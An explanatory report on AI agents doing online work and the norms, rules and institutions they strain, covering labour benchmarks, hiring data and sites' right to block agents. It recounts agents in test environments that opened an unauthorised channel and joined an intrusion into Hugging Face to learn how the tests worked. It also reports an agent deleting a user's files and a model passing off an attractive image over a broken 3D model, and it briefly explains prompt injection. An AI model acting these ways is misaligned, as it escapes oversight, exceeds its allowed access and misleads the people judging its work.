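# AI agents as online workers and the norms, rules and institutions they strain

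## AI workers, norms, rules and institutions

An AI agent is software that runs on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a browser, email or code. During 2026, people and firms began giving agents online work that people used to do, such as shopping, filing claims, submitting code, answering customers and, in a few places, filling staff positions. Most of the sites, offices and professions that receive this work developed when only a person could have submitted it, and their rules and habits still depend on that.

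In early October 2026, eBay locked the account of Alex Wennerberg, a 33-year-old software engineer, after an AI assistant posted more than 20 listings on his profile, according to Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026). Wennerberg had spent the week trying out the assistant, an invite-only product called Instinct. He had just finished listing an old blazer when eBay emailed him that someone might have entered his account without permission. The new listings had appeared suspiciously fast, so the company had removed them and reset his password. The email suggested that he consider running antivirus software.

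eBay's check was a reasonable one. People type slowly, and a sudden burst of listings is what a thief with a script would produce. But the check allowed for only two possibilities, the account holder or an intruder, and an assistant working with the holder's permission is neither. (eBay is also among the retailers that have recently banned outside shopping bots, though its email treated the matter as a break-in.)

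### Agents, bots and chatbots

A chatbot asked to help sell a blazer writes a description and leaves the rest to the seller. An agent logs in, fills in the form, looks at the page that comes back and decides what to do next. OpenAI's first agent, Operator, came out in January 2025 and used a browser as people do, by typing, clicking and scrolling. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) emphasize how little an agent's user has to specify. The agent takes a general instruction, forms its own plan and enters into transactions along the way. They borrow the example of an agent told to make $1 million on a retail platform in a few months, starting from $100,000.

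Older bots also act, but they follow a fixed script. *When Bots Join the Team* (2026), a study of the bots that help run open-source software projects, describes them as rule-based, template-driven, confined to one domain and unable to converse. Such a bot might post the same reminder whenever a contributor forgets a form, and its owner knows in advance everything it will do. Nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance, so its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, may learn only afterwards what it did. The study still counts rule-based bots as participants in a project, because each has a stable name that others can address. It cites experiments in which people applied social expectations to machines on the basis of equally slight cues.

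In this report, an AI worker is an AI agent with a task or standing role that a person would otherwise have handled remotely. An agent that does the job poorly still counts. Whom it works for matters more for rules and norms than how well it performs.

Instinct worked for a user, as do Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. The user's delegation, the grant of authority to act within stated limits, consists largely of choosing which accounts to connect, and to outsiders the agent's actions can look like the user's own. A firm may instead employ an agent to answer customers or sell goods, and outsiders then deal with it as the firm's representative. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta expects shoppers' agents to deal with sellers' agents and is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for these dealings, the Personal Agent Protocol.

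An agent can also hold a post, a standing position with duties and discretion, such as caseworker, editor or judge. The early examples come from science. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, cites two ventures, Agents4Science and aiXiv, in which agents serve as authors and reviewers, and considers what would follow if they also had editors' powers. An editor decides which findings enter the scientific record. Authors who submit papers do not choose the editor and cannot dismiss it, so an agent in that post would owe duties to people other than whoever installed it.

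### Rules, norms and institutions

The standard vocabulary comes from the economic historian Douglass North. His Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (North, 1993), defines institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". It divides them into formal constraints (laws, constitutions and other rules), informal constraints (norms of behaviour, conventions and self-imposed codes of conduct) and the enforcement of both. An earlier article, *Institutions* (North, 1991), also lists taboos, customs and traditions as informal constraints and property rights as formal ones.

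Here, a rule is a written requirement with a named enforcer, such as a law, a contract term or a site's terms of service. A norm is a shared, mostly unwritten expectation about conduct that people uphold through approval, blame and reputation. An institution is a lasting set of rules, norms and roles that organises an activity, as peer review organises scientific publishing.

North distinguished institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations (firms, parties, churches, universities), which are the players, although everyday speech also calls a university or a bank an institution. The company eBay is an organisation, and its terms of service are rules. The expectation that a seller will describe a worn blazer as worn is a norm and, very likely, also a rule. The institution is the online marketplace, with its listings, ratings and disputes, in which other companies and millions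 of sellers also take part. A change can damage the institution even if every organisation survives.

Formal rules can change overnight, while informal constraints such as norms change very slowly, as North said in his lecture *The Contribution of the New Institutional Economics* (UNU-WIDER). This suggests that written prohibitions on agents will come first, and shared expectations about their proper use much later. Events so far fit this pattern. The restaurant-booking service Resy, for example, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). North warned in his Nobel lecture that those with the bargaining power to make formal rules usually make them to serve their own interests. Online, that power belongs mostly to platforms, the companies that set the terms for using their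 services.

North's account also explains why cheap agents would disturb institutions. He argued that institutions matter because transactions are costly. People have to specify what they are exchanging and then enforce the bargain. He and John Wallis estimated that this work took up 45 percent of US national product in 1970. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to cut part of the cost by searching and comparing prices. Enforcement may not get cheaper at the same rate, and it may become more expensive if buyers can no longer tell who is selling.

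### Five assumptions about participants

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) notes that every theory of how agents ought to organize economically rests on a single observed case, humans. Most working institutions rest on the same case. The people who built them could assume that a participant had limited time, a stable identity, a reputation to lose and a sense of unwritten limits, and that someone, if only the participant, could be held responsible. They seldom wrote these assumptions down. Each becomes less reliable when an operator can copy the participant and run it all day for little money.

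Limited time is the most obvious of these. PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026) describes search engines, browsers and phone lines made for a person reading a screen at human speed. Many procedures also rely on friction (the time, effort, money or skill needed to use them) to limit how much they are used. Törnberg gives the example of scientific journals. Writing a paper used to take months, which kept submissions to roughly the number that volunteers could review. An agent can keep writing papers without needing rest. OpenAI's Dots agents are "always-on", and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

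How cheap AI agents are depends on who is paying. Muse is free for ordinary use but expensive for Meta to run. Early in 2026, Axios' *The bot population bomb* called running swarms of agents "expensive and exhausting". Prices have been falling, and OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* makes the more lasting point that copying shifts scarcity without ending it. Computing power, access and verification may all stay scarce. Journals and benefits offices are short of attention from the people who have to read what is sent in.

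States had to build the stable identity that now seems natural in people. Hadfield and Koh trace it to the Qin dynasty, which imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript people. Registers of births, identity numbers and licences came later, and courts and credit agencies now depend on them. These records tie together attributes that can be separated in an AI agent. According to *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, a designer can assign identity, memory, authority, ownership and payment rights separately, and can copy an agent's competence without copying its account or contractual history. A marketplace that has checked one copy therefore knows something about the next copy's skill but nothing about its debts.

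Reputation depends on identity, and here the reasoning can be more exact. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) considers a controller whose agent has earned a good name. The controller can go on trading honestly, or it can cheat once, keep what customers have entrusted to the agent, and return under a new identity. Let V be the value of continuing honestly, G the gain from cheating, C the cost of setting up a new identity, and W what that new identity will go on to earn. In this simplified form, cheating pays when

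G + W − C > V.

A person with one legal name faces a C that is close to prohibitive and a small W, so G would have to be enormous. When an agent works under a disposable name, C falls towards zero and W rises towards V, so a modest G is enough. The same controller may also run many agents at once and give up one of them.

The argument covers only agents that nobody has tied to an accountable principal. Instinct was using Wennerberg's account, so the lock applied to him. Personal agents create the opposite problem, because they put a real person's standing at risk for conduct that person may not have watched.

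No employment contract covers everything, so employers rely on workers' sense of unwritten limits. People fill in the gaps from shared norms, as Hadfield and Koh note, whereas developers typically train agents towards narrow goals such as the number of customers served. An employee who gets the password to a manager's inbox does not need to be told to leave the manager's other files alone. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent running on the free OpenClaw software access to her email, and it deleted files from her Mac. Human assistants can be careless too, but copies of an agent can make the same mistake in many places at once.

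Agents can develop conventions among themselves, which may differ from people's. Törnberg recounts an episode from July 2026 in which some 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and settled on shared practices. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked. The agents were cooperating, with norms of a sort, towards goals that nobody had assigned.

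Another problem is deciding whom to hold responsible when an agent makes a mistake. If a clerk loses a file, the office can find the clerk, but if an agent loses it, the candidates include the user, the firm that sells the assistant and the developer of the model, and each can reply that it never chose the action. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law seldom makes people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and the more general an instruction is, the less the person giving it can foresee. Törnberg would hold identifiable people or organisations accountable for the agents they operate and keep records of what those agents did.

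Institutions have accommodated participants that are not individual people before, but they have needed purpose-built arrangements to do it. Companies can outlive their founders, work through the night by hiring shifts, and close down to reopen under another name. The law handled this partly by making firms register before they can sue or be sued in a state's courts. Financial markets have long accepted orders from machines, though not always smoothly. Hadfield and Koh think automated trading probably worsened the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. When they wrote in September 2025, agents still lacked the basic arrangements of identity and registration.

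### How many people use personal agents

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts. A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. OpenAI launched Dots later in September for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on 2 December opened them to those paying $20, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI extended Dots to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

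The spending is much less impressive. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, the payment processor Stripe, which handles purchases for Muse, recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Stripe processed $40 billion in all payments over the same days a year earlier. Measured against that total, the agents' share would be about 0.05 percent. If the orders were the size Zuckerberg described, there were roughly 100,000 of them. Trust may be part of the reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 percent of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23 percent trusted it to handle transactions for them. Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, answered that the technology was three months old and that people who tried it seemed to be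 coming back.

Sales are a poor measure of the strain on institutions. Booking a table, sending a complaint or submitting a paper often involves no payment at the time, so Stripe's figure would leave out most of this activity. It would also have left out Wennerberg's 20 listings, which came from one user in his first week with an assistant.

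## How much remote work agents can do

User counts and sales figures show how often people use agents, but not how well agents do paid work. The most direct test of that so far is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built with the data company Scale AI. The researchers gave AI agents the same instructions that freelancers had received for projects they had already finished, then had people judge whether a client would have accepted the agents' results.

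### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They excluded work that must be done in person (local photography), work whose results take time to show (search-engine optimisation), work that a judge could not easily inspect through a web page (back-end programming) and projects that required dealing with other people. They then hired 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of checks and some additions from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animations, product designs, floor plans and data analyses. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raised the average to 28.9. Together the projects took over 6,000 hours and were worth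 more than $140,000 at the freelancers' own prices.

Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to carry it out, and the freelancer's finished product. The agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its product with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's version is worse, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version, and a client would accept it.
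3. A client would accept it, and it is better than the freelancer's version.

The automation rate is the percentage of projects that receive verdict 2 or 3. The researchers had tried detailed scoring checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. Projects get no partial credit, so an animation that needs one more hour of a professional's time counts the same as one that never opens. An agent with a low automation rate could therefore still save a freelancer a good deal of work.

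In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had reached 8.3 and 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent, a difference of less than one project.

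Better models account for only part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, points out that the original agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July, agents had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent played a demanding client and sent poor work back. Under these conditions, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8, though it also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8. These are the latest published scores. Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, so 16 percent is probably too low for December 2026.

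An agent that succeeds about one time in six may not save a client money. If every attempt used the full $150 and only 15.8 percent of the products were usable, each usable one would cost about $950, compared with the $633 the freelancers charged on average. Real costs would be lower, because many attempts finish under budget and prices have been falling, but the client would still have to check which attempts had worked.

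Judging agents' work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched the human average. But when it judged newer models, it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. One project shows how this can happen. The job was to redesign a bathroom, and GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. To catch the fake, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right program, and operating such programs is among the things agents do worst.

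On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer, although in programming, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI. Current models fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A manager therefore could not divide work between agents and staff by length alone.

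### Doing a task and holding a job

Brand and Burnham mainly object to what people might infer from a high score on the Remote Labor Index. In its tests, the brief contains everything the agent needs, and the agent works alone and delivers once. Employees go back and forth with whoever wants the work, partly to find out what that person wants. They also have to know the company's policies and which of 40 similarly named files is the current one. Brand and Burnham therefore think that even a near-perfect score would mean that professionals delegate more and spend more time checking, much as programmers already do, not that an agent could take over the profession.

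They compared the index with two other tests of economically valuable work. The scores below, from February 2026, are out of date, but the differences between them are informative.

| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | Information the agent receives | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual | 29 hours | Only what it needs | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | Much that is irrelevant | 30% |
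| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Only what it needs | 74% |

As of February, the share of remote work that agents could do was 4 percent on one test and 74 percent on another. The tests use different standards of success, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

The objection is weaker for freelancing. A freelancer often receives a brief, works alone and sends back a file, and Brand and Burnham accept that the tidy set-up is more realistic for such work. The gap between that set-up and a salaried job is much wider.

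In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client, using a price spreadsheet and some World Health Organization standards. Suppose that a real account manager spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week on quotes, 6 on reports, and the other 22 visiting hospitals, chasing late deliveries, deciding who gets a discount, and calming a customer to whom a colleague promised something impossible. If an agent takes over the quotes and reports, and the manager spends 4 hours a week briefing it and checking its work, the manager's week shrinks from 40 hours to 26.

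More than half of the manager's work was never in the test, so the agent has not taken the job. But a firm with three such managers now has 78 hours of work a week left for them, which two people can do. The firm may let one go, not replace the next one who leaves, or keep all three and quote for more business. An occupation can therefore lose jobs even if no agent can do all the work of any one of them. If the newest manager mostly wrote quotes, that job is the most likely to go.

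OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives further reasons why an occupation might survive even if many of its tasks are automated. Customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may require someone accountable, and lower costs may increase demand enough to raise employment. In jobs that involve discretion over other people's affairs, accountability may matter more than any individual task. OpenAI sells the technology and has an interest in reassuring people about it, but these are ordinary economic arguments, and which of them applies most in a given occupation is an empirical question.

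### Hiring since agents spread

The broadest evidence on hiring comes from *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses records from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. It counts a response as agentic if it ended with the model calling a tool, for instance to run code or read a file. Agentic use on OpenRouter, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), grew about 200-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, and its share of the total rose from 8.5 to 76.8 percent.

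The records do not show which firms were using agents, so the economists inferred each firm's exposure from the stock market. For every listed firm they estimated, over 26 weeks at a time,

r = α + βF + γm + ε,

where r is the firm's stock return in a given week, F is that week's growth in agentic use across OpenRouter, m is the return on the whole market, α is a constant and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The number β is the firm's exposure. It is high when the firm's shares tend to do well, relative to the market, in weeks when agent use jumps. They then matched these figures to 34.8 million US job advertisements from 1,784 firms.

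Firms with greater exposure went on to have lower growth in job postings. For a firm one standard deviation above the average, which would put its exposure above that of roughly five firms in six, growth was 2.11 percent lower over the next six months and 3.20 percent lower over nine. These results are associations, and some other change in a firm's business might move both its share price and its hiring.

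To better isolate cause and effect, Borri and colleagues used the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, on 29 September 2025. They fixed each firm's exposure at its level just before that date and found that, over the next six months, postings grew 4.73 percent less for each standard deviation of exposure. The result is causal only if postings at more and less exposed firms would otherwise have followed parallel paths. They had not detectably diverged in the months before the release, which supports that assumption but doesn't rule out another event that autumn affecting the same firms.

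The fall was concentrated among less experienced workers. After a further control for exposure to AI in general, postings for non-senior jobs grew 4.54 percent less, while the estimate for senior jobs was 0.39 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jobs asking for six or more years' experience showed no detectable fall either. Nor did advertised wages decline. This is roughly what the account manager's firm would look like from outside, with the same people in charge and fewer openings below them. (Open-source projects have a related worry about losing the small tasks on which beginners learn.)

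Other results fit less well with the idea that agents are taking over employees' tasks. If they were, job postings should have fallen most in occupations whose tasks language models can do. Borri and colleagues tried three published rankings of occupations by AI exposure, and none consistently predicted where postings fell more. Postings fell steeply at health firms but hardly at all at technology and telecoms firms, where one might expect coding agents to matter most. Some firms may be hiring less because they expect agents to do the work later. The measure of firms' exposure is also built from share prices, so it may pick up something besides agents. Firms with higher exposure were more likely to mention AI agents in company filings over the following six months, but that is weak evidence that an agent is doing anyone's job.

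Workers report fewer job losses than the public debate might suggest. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) puts losses at about 3 percent of workers, based on a poll of 1,250 employed adults. Between 2023 and 2026, 6 percent of those polled had moved into roles that AI created, and 9 percent had received promotions linked to it. But a poll of employed people misses anyone who lost a job and has not found another. It also misses graduates who are out of work because employers never advertised the jobs they would have applied for, and Borri and colleagues' results suggest that much of the effect may be in those unadvertised jobs.

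### What clients pay freelancers for

Freelance markets should react sooner, because clients there buy work one task at a time. Early losses were modest. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* found that after the AI tools of 2022 appeared, freelancers in occupations exposed to them lost about 2 percent of their contracts and 5 percent of their earnings. Experienced, higher-priced freelancers had the largest losses.

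In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied how clients chose among freelancers on Upwork, following 49,610 freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They sorted the information on each freelancer's profile into four groups: self-presentation, credentials, reputation (ratings, badges and past clients' comments) and price. For each quarter, they built models that predicted how many contracts a freelancer would win, using every possible combination of the four groups. They measured each group's importance by how much, on average, adding it changed the prediction. They then compared trades where AI can do much of the work, such as translation, with trades where it can do little, such as music production, to see how each group's importance changed after ChatGPT's release.

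In the most exposed trades, the combined importance of self-presentation, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8 percent relative to unexposed trades, and the importance of price rose by 1.1 percent. By the last year of data, the figures were 10.1 and 1.8 percent. Some of the fall was inevitable because the four measures must add up to predicted demand, and demand in the most exposed trades dropped by about 7 percent. The rise in the importance of price is smaller but more informative, because the drop in demand did not require it.

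Siddiq and Zhang found that demand in exposed trades shifted towards cheaper freelancers, weakly at first and clearly by 2025. This counts against another possible reason for price mattering more, which is that clients had started to read a high price as a sign of quality. They call the shift commoditization. If AI makes everyone's output more alike, clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong record. Reputation, which online markets have relied on to help keep sellers honest, already mattered less in these trades while nearly all the sellers were presumably still people.

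Like the Claude Code comparison, this design supports a causal reading only if the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Before ChatGPT, the three non-price measures did move in parallel, but price was already drifting slightly, by about a seventh of the later effect. The profiles come from a single snapshot in March 2026, so they exclude people who had closed their accounts, who may have fared worst. The study also covers the arrival of generative AI as a whole, and much of the effect may come from freelancers and clients using chatbots rather than agents.

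AI hurt experienced freelancers but spared experienced employees, and the difference between tasks and jobs may explain why. A senior employee is valuable partly for knowing the firm, its customers and its unwritten arrangements, which an agent doesn't learn from a brief. An expensive freelancer sells the same kind of self-contained work as a cheap one, only better, and AI narrows the difference in quality. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

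OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork on 10 November 2026, gives a more optimistic account of the same market, with larger budgets and more work for AI-related projects. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets for these projects were about 52 percent higher than for other postings in the same line of work and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, while hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days.

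These figures are associations, and both firms have a stake in them. OpenAI sells AI, and Upwork earns money when clients hire people. The comparison also leaves out every project that clients gave to an AI model instead of posting. AI-related budgets could be larger even while total freelance work shrank, and in Siddiq and Zhang's figures, demand in the most exposed trades does appear to have shrunk relative to the rest.

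### Why organisations may adapt slowly

Bryan (2025) argues in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a published comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, that the economic effects of better agents will trail the technology, perhaps by many years. An employee can try out a chatbot alone, but the most valuable uses of agents, such as negotiating purchases or coordinating departments, require changes to what Bryan calls architecture, the relatively fixed features of an organisation and the society around it. Architecture includes reputations, communication norms, senior managers' skills, long-standing business relationships, laws and licensing rules. These features exist because they once suited the available technology, and people have built careers around them.

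A carmaker might want an agent to find a supplier for a part. The agent needs to know what the rest of the company is planning, and some of that is known only to employees who may lose by sharing it. A worker might hide how much time the new part would save. Managers whose careers depend on the choice will try to influence it. If the agent does negotiate a 20,000-page contract that covers every contingency, somebody has to sign it, and Bryan asks whether a person should be liable for a document that no person could read. He considers making the agent understand its instructions and try to follow them the easiest part. He thinks it is harder to deal with the reactions of other people and agents, harder still to get information from them, and hardest to get partners, customers and regulators to let the agent act.

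His historical comparison is a farmer in 1885, who could easily have foreseen electric light and a faster trip to market. The larger gains came from tractors and water pumps, and tractors needed new ploughs, bigger farms, grain silos and mechanics before they paid off. Thirty years later, many farmers had still seen little of the benefit.

The comparison probably overstates the delay. Farmers had to wait for someone to build silos and power lines, whereas an agent can use the websites and software that people already use. Since Bryan wrote, the use of agents has grown far faster than the use of tractors ever did. But heavy use is compatible with his argument if most of it is programmers and office workers handing over tasks within jobs that otherwise stay the same. Even the fall in job postings fits his argument, because a firm can stop advertising junior posts without redesigning anything.

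Individuals have still less to reorganise. Someone who connects Muse or Instinct to an eBay account needs no new managers, contracts or career structure, and can start using the agent the same day. The first obstacle they meet from Bryan's list is that the other side may not let the agent in, as Wennerberg found when eBay locked his account.

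## Whether people may send agents where they may go themselves

eBay lets Alex Wennerberg list a blazer, and one might think that this covers listing it through a helper. Many large sites disagree when the helper is software. They rely on rules and defences from a time when automated visitors were mostly nuisances. In 2026 a US appeals court and a US senator both took up the question of how to treat an agent that a customer has sent.

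### How sites handled bots before agents

The mildest defence is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the automated programs that should stay away and the pages they should avoid. A search engine's crawler is supposed to read the file first and obey it, though nothing forces it to. Most scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) have still respected these files, according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026). PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon used its file in August 2025 to tell AI crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away.

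Bot detection targets programs that ignore the file. A site, or a security firm it hires, looks for signs that no person is present. It checks the reputation of the visitor's internet address and the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or program sends to identify itself. It also looks for traces of a browser running without a screen, and for pages requested faster than anyone could read them. Suspicious visitors get a puzzle or an error page. A check of this kind locked Wennerberg's account.

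Companies can also restrict agents by contract, through their terms of service. Those of Amazon, LinkedIn, eBay and the New York Times all prohibit some form of automated use, such as bots, scraping, password sharing or using content to train AI. The terms bind only people who agreed to them, usually account holders, but if those people break them, the company can close their accounts or sue them.

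The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, lets companies sue those who enter their computers without authorization. In a dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that scraped its profiles, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that copying public pages was not unauthorized access. But hiQ later lost on the claim that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and accepted $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

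Companies have also sued under the old law of trespass. In 2000 a federal court barred Bidder's Edge, an auction aggregator, from crawling eBay, where its crawler generated about 1.5 percent of daily traffic. California's Supreme Court later rejected a similar claim by Intel against a man who had sent mass emails to its employees, because the emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers.

These arrangements worked tolerably well because bots usually looked different from customers and were used to copy prices, harvest data or send spam rather than to buy. A site that blocked them rarely lost a sale.

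### An agent in the user's own browser

Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, removes much of that difference. It includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for, say, a phone charger from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers work out the next step and send instructions back to the browser, which carries them out on the user's computer. Amazon receives only page requests from the user's own computer, under the user's login.

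None of the older defences works well against this. Browsers don't check robots.txt, because a person is supposed to be steering them. The agent uses the customer's own internet address and a valid login, and it can avoid the patterns of mouse movement and scrolling that sites used to detect earlier bots. An honest user-agent string would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, but Perplexity declined to use one. That leaves the terms of service, which Amazon can enforce if it notices the agent, but the penalty would fall on a customer who was trying to buy a charger.

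Other tools besides Comet can do this. The free agent software OpenClaw can take over a browser in which its user has already logged in, and some Chrome plug-ins work similarly. Pattison and colleagues point out that criminals can imitate the same pattern by routing their traffic through home internet connections. A site that guesses wrongly will either block a customer's agent or admit a criminal.

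Whether a person is typing is no longer a good guide to whether a visitor is welcome on a site. It would be more useful for the site to know whether the account holder sent the visitor and what the visitor is authorized to do. Authenticated delegation, a technical proof of whom an agent acts for, is meant to supply this information. But a site could still refuse an agent that had such proof, and whether sites should be free to do so is a moral and legal question.

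### The case for a right to delegate

Pattison and colleagues, who include the philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Noam Kolt, think that sites should usually have to let such agents in. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The user is entitled to use the site.
2. An agent that the user has authorised claims no new entitlement. It is only the means by which the user exercises an existing one.
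3. Blocking the agent therefore restricts the user, and a company with power over people's lawful conduct may restrict it only to address a concrete risk, by the least restrictive means available.

A site should therefore admit the agent unless it can point to such a risk and can deal with it only by keeping the agent out.

They put this into practice through three principles. One of these, the principle of delegation, creates a strong presumption that people may use a service through an authenticated agent, provided that the agent stays within the authority its user gave it and the limits that apply to that user. An agent would lose this presumption if it also copied pages to train its maker's next model.

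Transparency would require sites to disclose which agents they admit or block and why, and agents to identify themselves and their principals. But if a person could have visited anonymously, the agent would only need to show that somebody had authorised it.

Proportional restriction uses a three-part test borrowed from law. A restriction must be well suited to its stated aim, be the least restrictive way to achieve it, and not impose burdens that outweigh its benefits. Evidence of risk can come from past incidents or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur, but speculation is not enough.

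To support the idea that an agent adds no new claim, Pattison and colleagues compare it to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient. The relative acts on the patient's authority, so ignoring the relative means ignoring the patient. But the relative steps in because the patient can't decide, whereas most shoppers can use Amazon themselves. The comparison fits people whose disabilities make a site hard to use, and on its own it would justify admitting agents only for people like them. Their other comparison, with a browser, is closer. Sites shouldn't make access depend on which browser a customer prefers, and Pattison and colleagues regard an agent as one more piece of software the customer chooses.

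One could argue that a website may stop a customer from sending an agent, just as a gym may stop a member from sending a friend in his place. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend would get something he might otherwise have paid for, while an agent was never going to buy a membership. That is true of the software, but the company behind it may charge for the agent, learn from what the agent sees and come between the site and its customers.

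Perplexity and Amazon each compare AI agents to something that suits their case. CX Dive reports that Perplexity accuses Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor". Amazon compares the agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Meta's Muse resembles both hired labor and a delivery app, because each user has an agent that runs errands as an assistant would, but one company supplies agents to millions of people, which is more like a delivery service.

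A user's entitlement to use a site may not extend to sending an agent. A customer's entitlement to use Amazon comes largely from a contract with Amazon, and the contract forbids unauthorized agents. Amazon can say that customers are entitled only to shop by hand, just as a theatre ticket entitles its holder to watch the play but not to film it. Anyone who defends agents by appealing to the user's entitlement therefore has to explain why a site shouldn't be free to set such a term.

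Pattison and colleagues base their principles on the claim that platforms have power over people and shouldn't use it arbitrarily. This is persuasive for a marketplace that dominates online shopping or a bank that holds someone's wages, but much less so for a small bookshop or hobby forum, whose visitors can easily go elsewhere. They state their principles for platforms in general, but their argument best supports a duty on large ones.

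### Five tests of the argument

Server load is a legitimate reason for restricting agents. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent working on one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. If one visitor in 20 sent such an agent, agents would account for just over half of the traffic, and the site would have to handle almost twice as much as before. But a limit on requests per account, or a charge above some limit, would deal with this, so a complete ban would be more restrictive than necessary. The figure of 20 is also hearsay, and most automated load still comes from scrapers collecting training data. Sites could keep blocking those scrapers while allowing agents.

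The argument is harder to defend when advertising pays for a page, because an agent can read the page without anyone seeing the adverts. Pattison and colleagues doubt that this justifies a ban, because the law allows people to use ad-blockers and an agent has much the same effect. But publishers are also free to withhold articles from readers who block their adverts, as many do, and by the same reasoning they could turn agents away.

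Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will eventually pay publishers small sums for each page, so that people don't have to decide whether an article is worth a few cents. Some publishers already license their content to AI companies. But a small newspaper without such a deal has a better case for blocking agents than Amazon does, because Amazon makes money from the sale even if nobody sees an advert.

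Banks have better grounds for caution than most sites. Language models sometimes treat text they read as instructions from their user, and attackers can exploit this by hiding commands in a web page or email, which is called prompt injection. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that prompt injection could lead an agent to make unauthorized purchases or reveal confidential information. A bank need not wait for a theft before acting, because Pattison and colleagues accept credible evidence from safety tests. But it does need to consider less restrictive measures than a ban, such as letting agents read balances but asking the account holder to approve every payment. That would protect the money, though perhaps not the account information. Nobody has settled who bears the loss when an authorized agent makes a payment its user didn't want, so a bank may reasonably be stricter than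 a shop.

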